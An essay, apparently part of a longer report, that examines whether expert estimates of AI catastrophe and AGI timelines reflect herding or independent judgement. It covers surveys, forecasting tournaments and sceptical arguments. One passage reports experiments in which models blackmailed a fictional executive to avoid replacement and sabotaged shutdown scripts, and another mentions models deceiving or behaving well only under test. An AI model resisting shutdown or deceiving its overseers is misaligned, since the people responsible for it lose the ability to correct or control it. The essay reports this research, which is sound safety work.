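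Half of those who answered, or about 7% of everyone invited, put the risk at 5% or more. The share among all 20,000 invited could be anywhere from 7%, if none of those who didn't answer agreed, to 93%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't show where the field lies between them. In response to the complaint about wording, AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that the survey asked about outcomes like extinction in four wordings, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. That is a good answer to the complaint, but it doesn't address who took part.

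Answers can depend a lot on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question before a public event. Their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers, when AI had improved a good deal.

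The sceptics' figure comes from a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, who were asked "What worries you most about AI?" and answered in their own words. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3.4% named existential risk, and concludes that most were not preoccupied with it. But the answers varied so much that only 10.6% named even the most common worry, malicious use. Another 4.0% named the problem of keeping AI under control. The two surveys do not contradict each other, because a researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance could easily worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

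Survey organizers sometimes misreport what they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute first published a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert could expect 23% of colleagues to say so and still be sure those colleagues would be wrong. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute changed the wording after readers objected.

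### When the two sides talked

The institute has twice tested whether discussion brings experts closer to agreement. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, involved 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. They had months to argue and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert ended up putting the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median estimates were 3% and 0.38%.

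The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, estimated a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, estimated 0.12%. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither had changed its view much. They also looked for questions that events would soon settle, but the answer to one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one point.

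The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time. So the sceptics mainly doubted that disaster would come this century, and had much less doubt that AI could do terrible harm.

These beliefs probably didn't come purely from an information cascade, because they survived dozens of hours of contrary argument, which should have overturned them if they had. They may have rested on general assumptions about how quickly the world changes, or on attachment to a camp.

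### Whether the probabilities mean anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore all estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid strikes. Extinction by AI has no similar cases and no such theory, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

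A good track record doesn't help much, because people can't tell from it whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster's estimate for a one-in-a-million danger would be 10,000 times too high, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that under a common scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

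They also suspect that the estimates are inflated. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and in the AI safety community a high estimate can be a way to show commitment. Scoring rules severely penalize a forecaster for giving almost no chance to something that then happens, so it is safer to guess high. They warn that later forecasters may herd by starting from the published medians, which would narrow the range of estimates without any new evidence.

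The point about track records is hard to answer and is a good reason not to treat 3% and 5% as measurements. The point about scoring is less convincing, because superforecasters, who are the most used to being scored, gave the lowest estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor also go further than their argument allows when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. As one reader replied, if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit people's freedom is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

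### One consensus, two camps or neither

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and described two worldviews. Some experts see AI as a tool that its users can always switch off, while others expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Those who were least worried also knew least about AI safety research. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on.

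The survey shows that certain beliefs tend to go together, but it doesn't show that experts fall into two separate groups. Field drew a link between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in the survey came from a single fellowship programme.

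The adversarial collaboration can't show that there are two camps either, because the organisers recruited people who disagreed. The 2022 tournament offers better evidence. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold spread, while the medians for AI experts and superforecasters differed only about eightfold. At least a quarter of the AI experts gave lower estimates than the median superforecaster.

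Experts therefore agree only in part. Most accept that catastrophe is possible, though a few well-known researchers, such as Yann LeCun, put the chance at practically zero. No expert group in the table has a typical estimate above 50%, and even the AI safety leaders' median was 25%. On policy, many prominent AI scientists signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction a global priority, and the Delphi specialists gave governments and regulators much of the responsibility for most of the 24 risks. But Field's respondents disagreed about how fast to build AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restrictions on AI development, favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

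The tournament's AI experts gave answers spanning a 48-fold range, which is too wide to look suspicious, but doesn't rule out copying within smaller circles. Before the 59 AI safety leaders met in 2026, some had access to memos arguing for particular priorities. In the discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, an organiser accepted that the memos had probably influenced some answers, but thought many people had replied before reading them. Recording which memos each person had read before answering would have settled this.

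## Whether concern about AI catastrophe shows the signs

Critics who attribute the concern about AI to herding usually mean a circle of researchers, forecasters and funders who know one another, many through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Most people in this circle put the chance of AI catastrophe at several per cent or more and want governments to act. The wide spread of estimates among experts in general doesn't rule out herding within this smaller group.

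### Shared source

In 2024 AI Impacts listed ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence, and named people who had discussed each one favourably. These lists of names have 20 entries but only 13 different people. Five of them (Nick Bostrom, Joe Carlsmith, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo) account for 12 entries. AI Impacts warns in a footnote that the arguments often don't use independent evidence, so a reader who finds all ten mildly convincing shouldn't treat them as ten separate reasons to worry.

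The tenth argument is that experts take the risk seriously. If a survey makes a researcher more worried and that researcher then answers the next one, the earlier respondents' opinions count twice. But readers could vote on the arguments, and one commenter was surprised that this one was doing worst. Another replied that five years earlier one could have claimed a near-consensus of experts against taking the risk seriously.

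Forecasts of how soon powerful AI will arrive depend on even fewer sources. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a coding task can be before AI usually fails at it. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, built its first model on those measurements, a method that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say has "huge weaknesses". The careers charity 80,000 Hours lists both METR's measurements and the AI Futures model among the sources for its episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

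The same people also appear in different groups. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cites Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, but notes that one of its leaders, Eli Lifland, also worked on the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario. Counting the two groups' views as separate opinions would partly count Lifland twice.

People in this circle have written about the problem themselves. Many distinguish an "independent impression", what someone would think without knowing others' opinions, from an "all-things-considered" view, which takes those opinions into account. In a 2023 essay about his scepticism, Nuño Sempere, another Samotsvety forecaster, complained that people had put far more effort into finding arguments for the risk than against it, and that those convinced by the arguments for it were the ones who stayed.

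It is hard to keep an impression independent of other people's views. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first described their own forecasts by how close they were to two of the authors' forecasts. After working through the numbers, the commenter found this description inaccurate and moved to slightly later dates.

### Lost caveats

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might surpass people in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but thought a later date more likely than not. For example, if a forecaster gives the years from 2027 to 2031 chances of 15%, 12%, 10%, 8% and 7%, the most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2031. Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2031 when the scenario came out, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*.

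Many readers missed the distinction. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported Daniel Kokotajlo's reminder that 2027 had never been a certainty, though many had assumed it was. The year in the scenario's title had invited such misunderstandings, and *AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 to prevent them.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI's developers think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worried that others would repeat the warning as if it set a date. But Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, kept the "could" and said whose opinion it was.

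Forecasters sometimes drop their own caveats. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. It also predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Its headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omitted both the probability and the condition.

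When an estimate is repeated, the outcome it refers to can change as well as the probability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) credits Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with a 25% estimate of human extinction. But Amodei told an Axios event in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides extinction.

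Carlsmith's 2021 report on AI that seeks power is a better example of how to handle uncertainty. He broke the argument into six steps, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held, and multiplied them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The Iraq analysts built judgments on earlier judgments, which hid the weak steps, whereas anyone can see the weak steps in Carlsmith's argument and change them. His 5% estimate is still only as good as the six guesses behind it, which people seldom mention when they quote it.

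### Costly dissent

One foundation, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), has paid for a large share of AI safety research. Carlsmith, Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, three of the 13 people on AI Impacts' lists, worked there. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, who is Amodei's sister. In a circle this small, a harsh critic may be criticising a friend, a former colleague or a future funder. Someone who decides the risk is negligible also has little reason to stay in a job devoted to reducing it, so the field can lose doubters even if nobody punishes them.

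On the other hand, the circle pays for criticism. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest to challenge its views on AI and gave one of the prizes to "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default". Kokotajlo and colleagues offered prizes for alternatives to their scenario. Manuel recommended the scenario to newcomers and sceptics in a forum post, *AI 2027*, and asked for good critiques of it. Sceptics also have large audiences elsewhere. The economics blog Noahpinion published the sceptic Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) and introduced Naam as one of the world's greatest futurists.

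Lack of contact with critics may be a bigger problem than punishment of dissent. One commenter on AI Impacts' list of counterarguments, a member of the community, found them "consistently bad" and suspected that the compilers hadn't been talking to good critics.

### Neglected contrary results

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have a good record of reporting evidence against themselves. These were Lifland's median dates for AI that beats top experts:

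| When | Median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the team's model, and higher test scores than he had expected |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Later results from the model, discounted in case it was wrong |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | First results from a new model |

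Lifland and Kokotajlo then scored their scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. When progress picked up, they moved their dates earlier again (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had found some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, but in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) he reported that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

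Some cases of explaining a miss away are milder. Forecasters expected AI to score close to 90% on a standard programming test by the end of 2025, but the best score was about 80%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calls this "slightly puzzling", but concludes that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their minds much because of it.

All of these results are about speed. Records of how people treated evidence about danger are harder to find. Older arguments relied partly on the worry that a machine would misunderstand what people wanted. Today's language models understand this rather well, as a commenter pointed out to AI Impacts, whose list of counterarguments had omitted it. The usual reply, that an AI can understand human wishes without sharing them, is reasonable, but anyone who gives it should say what behaviour would count as evidence that an AI does share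 them. If good behaviour is only ever taken as a sign that the AI is hiding something, the theory has the same fault as the one about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

### Early closure and suspicious closeness

Some people concerned about AI catastrophe treat the question as settled. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most public statements claim less. An open letter in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. That leaves room for evidence to end the ban, though the letter didn't specify a test. Testing the rival view is also unusually difficult for people who are concerned, because they think the most direct test, building superintelligence, could kill everyone.

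Suspicious closeness between estimates is the sign that fits worst. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, Carlsmith first estimated 5%, and the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 gave a median of 25%. If they had copied one another's numbers, their estimates would be closer together, although they could still have copied one another's arguments.

### Evidence from outside the circle

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped revive neural networks, left Google in 2023 and said he no longer thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, became worried and said so publicly the same year. Neither made his name in AI safety, and both were warning about their own life's work. But they are long-standing colleagues, so their changes of mind aren't fully independent evidence.

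Concern has since spread. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that leading figures in the field support Coxon's warning. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey of American officials about losing control of AI. Nearly half of the respondents had worked for the Defense Department. The officials belong to a different profession, but they may have formed their views by reading the same few authors.

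Tests of AI behaviour depend less on anyone's opinion. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI would resist being switched off because it couldn't achieve its goal afterwards, an early version of instrumental convergence. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave AI models control of a fictional company's email, which included messages showing that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and models from other companies often did the same. That year the safety group Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

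These results modestly support the people who predicted them. Suppose someone put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5%, and thought such behaviour was 90% likely to appear if catastrophe was coming and 50% likely if it wasn't. Seeing it should raise their estimate to about 9%. The researchers had designed the scenarios to encourage this behaviour, and the models had learned from text that includes many stories of machines resisting shutdown. Blackmailing a fictional executive also doesn't show that a model could defeat real safeguards, let alone overpower humanity.

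Evidence of worrying behaviour is therefore compatible with low present danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

### Who moved whom in November 2026

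On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study of the company. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the group's forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

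On 19 November Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported another revision. Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The evidence behind the article's forecasts was that AI was speeding up research, which is also what METR had measured. The AI Futures Project called METR's study its biggest single source and supported it with several other methods:

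| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| The project's model, restricted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's study |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of AI progress |
| Extending the share of research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 | A graph published by Anthropic |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff's own estimates |

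The four dates roughly agree, but they draw heavily on what was happening at one company, Anthropic. If its recent progress was a temporary spurt, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

Outsiders can't fully check the main source either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Like the analysts who relied on Curveball, many people had to trust a source they couldn't question. But METR published its doubts along with its estimate, while readers of the Iraq Estimate weren't warned about Curveball.

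Shared evidence is enough to explain why both groups moved in the same direction. That evidence also surprised the AI Futures Project, whose most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. But the order of events is also consistent with copying, and the two groups had ties. Sempere co-founded Sentinel and had worked with Lifland at Samotsvety.

Dated private forecasts would help to settle it. If Sentinel's forecasters had written down their new dates between 5 and 10 November, they could have used METR's study but not the AI Futures Project's reaction to it. Their calculations would also help. The project calculated from METR's estimates that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. A forecaster who simply took 80% of the doubling would get 1.8. If Sentinel's notes used 1.7 without a calculation, that would suggest it had relied on the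 project's interpretation of the study as well as the study itself.

Others drew different conclusions from METR's study. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that it had moved many people towards earlier dates. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and feared that some people were overreacting. He also asked why they had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. They may have been waiting for others to move first, which would be herding, or they may have sensibly trusted an outside group more than companies with something to sell.

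Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, went further and withdrew an earlier endorsement of METR's findings. Some of the reported speed-ups, including a twelvefold one in October, came from informal polls that Anthropic staff answered with emoji. Tadepalli calculated that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI's researchers were asked about a similar trade, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Tadepalli also suspected that Anthropic had given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. The paper called people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric".

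Readers can test that last charge against later forecasts. If the people who brought their dates forward because of METR's study push them back by a similar amount when equally good contrary evidence arrives, they are following the evidence. Lifland did this in 2025. It is too early to know whether the rest will.

### The comparison with overpopulation

The psychologist Steven Pinker drew the comparison in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he listed overpopulation among the "four horsemen of the modern apocalypse" and hostile AI among the more exotic recent threats. He meant that experts have predicted disaster before and the world has survived. This is a fair reason to be suspicious of such forecasts in general, but it can't show that a particular one is wrong, because nobody would be left to record a forecast of extinction that came true.

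The alarms about AI and population share some features. The AI Futures Project's methods mostly extend recent trends, much as the Paddocks extended trends in population and harvests. Both alarms produced confident titles with dates in them, and both led to drastic proposals. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Ehrlich supported compulsory population control, and his case shows why it is important to count the harm a remedy would do if the forecast is wrong.

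But the famine forecasts failed largely because technology improved faster than the forecasters expected, and faster technology is what worries the AI forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected too little progress. Only the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much. The closest equivalent to the new wheat would be a breakthrough in making AI safe. People who are certain that AI will kill everyone may be ruling that out too early, as Ehrlich did with the wheat.

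People could also see a bad harvest coming and respond. Prices rose, farmers planted more and governments imported grain. An AI that escaped human control might leave no time for a second attempt. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether it would, so the comparison with bad harvests can't settle that question.

Another difference is that several of the loudest warnings about AI come from people who build it, whereas Ehrlich had no part in growing or selling food. GZERO Media's *AI leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports that the heads of the top American AI companies had publicly backed stricter regulation. Such warnings may be partly self-serving, since they make the product sound powerful and strict rules can keep out smaller rivals. They are still stronger evidence than a warning from an outsider, because regulation could cost these companies a great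 deal.

As with overpopulation, herding may be easier to find in claims other than the most alarming one. People concerned about AI catastrophe disagree widely about how likely it is, and their forecasts of how soon the danger will arrive depend most heavily on a shared source.

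## Whether the dismissal of AI risk shows the signs

People who dismiss AI risk may be making either of two claims:

- AI will not become very capable soon.
- Very capable AI would not cause a catastrophe.

Someone can hold either claim without the other, though much of the dismissal used to rest on the first, that AGI was far away. In Field's survey, 42% of AI experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Events have since tested that claim, while the second remains unsettled.

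### The record on AI's progress

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances that forecasters had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
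| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' four probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' to about 1 in 500. These figures overstate the failure, because a single mistake about the pace of AI could have caused all four misses. But the forecasters didn't underestimate technological progress in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

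Forecasts about mathematics then missed by more. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was less cautious, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. An AI solved one in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. A computer had checked every step, and others have independently verified the result (Williams 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*).

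Those who dismissed rapid AI progress have been wrong about what AI can do, but not about its effect on the economy so far. Most forecasters expected AI to have had little effect on employment and national income by now, and Todd accepts that they were right.

### Copying, or the same old trend

A forecast from 2026 suggests how so many people came to be too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. On a closely related measure, which requires only 50% reliability, Williams reports that the length doubled about every seven months from 2019, and every three to four months from 2024. With about 8.4 months of the year left, the two rates of doubling give different answers:

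- every seven months: 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours
- every four months: 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) ≈ 6.4 hours

The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR reported on 8 May, before the survey closed, that a model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes. The forecasts' match with the older trend may be partly luck, but panelists who had each extended that trend would have given these answers without seeing one another's. Todd describes doing something similar. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends.

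Forecasters had even less history to use for the question about Millennium problems. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer points out that they knew little more than that mathematicians had solved one of the seven. One solution in the 25 years after the prizes began in 2000 implies about an 8% chance that anyone will solve another in the next two years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

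The forecasters could also have copied one another. The tournament put them into teams, and superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, as Rose Hadshar points out in a summary of the tournament's results on AI. But their estimates weren't suspiciously close. On the later expert panel, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts on a hard programming test, yet a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030. Reliance on the same historical trend explains the error better than copying does.

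Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters also raised their expectation of AI's impact in 2040 by about 0.4 levels on a ten-level scale, and experts raised theirs by 0.2. Both changes were small but in the right direction. The institute also published its forecasters' mistakes itself.

Public commentary shows more early closure. Williams lists the slogans: language models are "stochastic parrots" that only recombine text they have seen, they are fancy autocomplete, or they are about to "hit a wall". When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted AI's success in mathematics in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". These slogans don't include a probability, so people who use them have no estimate to revise when a result goes against them. Dissenters also faced mild disapproval. Todd says many people accused him of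 falling for company hype in March 2025, over an article that turned out to be too cautious.

### Whether the first failure sinks the second claim

Sceptics who misjudged how fast AI would progress may still be right about its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions did not correlate with their estimates of long-term risk. This should reassure sceptics only modestly, because many of the questions were about energy or weapons.

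The forecasters' answers show how much the two claims depend on each other. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters who had put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.225% raised it to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question covered extinction from any cause. By these answers, a superforecaster who now expects AGI soon should think extinction about four times as likely as before, but still very unlikely, so the second dismissal needs its own arguments.

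### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed of these arguments in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge.

First, AI affects the world only when people build products with it and reorganise their work around those products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and for good reason. One hospital program for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but later missed two-thirds of cases.

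Second, harm requires power, and a capable system has only the power people give it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they would limit its power with methods engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs and restricting each program's access as much as possible.

Third, a dangerous system would usually fail an easier test before anyone trusted it with a harder one. Nobody would let a robot run a factory if it had stolen paperclips when told to fetch them quickly. Some AI systems, though, might behave well only while being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch it.

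They call catastrophe from AI that acts against its makers' intentions a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Their example is an asteroid. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, but further measurements ruled out an impact.

This argument draws on economic history and computer security and doesn't rely on AI progress slowing down, so it is separate from the forecasts that failed. But it supports a weaker conclusion than many readers take from it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and put no probabilities on the others, so someone could accept their whole account of the most likely future and still think there was a 5% chance of catastrophe. They also leave out military AI.

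The weak point of the second step is its assumption that AI will not be much more capable than people working with AI. To make this testable, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have already falsified these predictions or soon will. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that it is unclear how much slack to allow, so it is easy to dispute whether the predictions have failed. They also expected that AI would leave people far behind on few tasks. Research mathematics may now be one of those tasks. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the Riemann proof, Alpöge guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end.

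Slow adoption offers the least protection inside AI companies, which can use a new model to help build the next one before any customer has it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought a gradual increase in automated research more likely than a sudden jump, and wrote that their argument for slow effects would hold however fast AI methods improved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a leading machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct unless there was a discontinuity, for example from AI that keeps improving itself. The position has therefore gained an explicit caveat rather than lost one. By adding it, Narayanan also concedes that the framework may not cover the scenario that worries people most.

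In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announce a non-profit that will gather evidence on self-improving AI, among other things. They also count aligning AI with human intentions as one of several defences they favour. "Dismissal" is a poor word for their position, because they doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe but still treat the question as open.

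### How independent the sceptics are

Sceptics come from several fields. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, and Steven Pinker is a psychologist. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compare AI with bureaucracy in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a blog post of remarks to a meeting of historians, says that people are taking up AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

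This variety makes a shared professional bias less likely, but the arguments may be less varied than the professions. The historians' speaker borrowed Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase, and the same institute published both of the long essays. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay quickly became the most influential thing either had done. Nobody seems to have listed the sceptics' arguments and sources as AI Impacts did for the other side, so we can't tell which side relies on fewer people.

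The clearest sign of herding among sceptics comes from Narayanan and Kapoor themselves. Interest in their essay on AI as normal technology surged after August 2025, when many users found OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, disappointing, and some of the essay's new supporters were unaware of its caveats. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called the surge "strange", because their argument does not depend on how good any one product is. They had already seen opinion swing on whether bigger models would keep getting better, "based on almost no new information". People who changed their minds about the next few decades over one product launch were probably responding to the mood around them, or had little evidence to begin with.

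Some dismissals criticize the origin or wording of the worry without addressing its content. Farrell and Shalizi trace the debate to 1990s science fiction and call it "a scandal" that the dream still shapes discussion. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, describes a "panic over rogue synthetic minds" and blames it on broken metaphors. These debunking arguments may explain why the idea spread, but a danger that novelists described first can still be real.

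### Do sceptics know the arguments they reject?

Field's survey asked experts whether they agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research.

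The evidence that ignorance explains the dismissal is thin. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence" correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The sample included a few safety researchers, who mostly knew the terms and were very worried, and they alone could have produced much of the correlation. The cause could also run the other way, because people who worry about a danger read about it. Field partly tested the explanation by having each participant read a short passage. Opinions barely moved, even among those who read an argument for taking the risk seriously. A few minutes' reading can't replace years of study, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, one would expect it to have changed opinions a little more.

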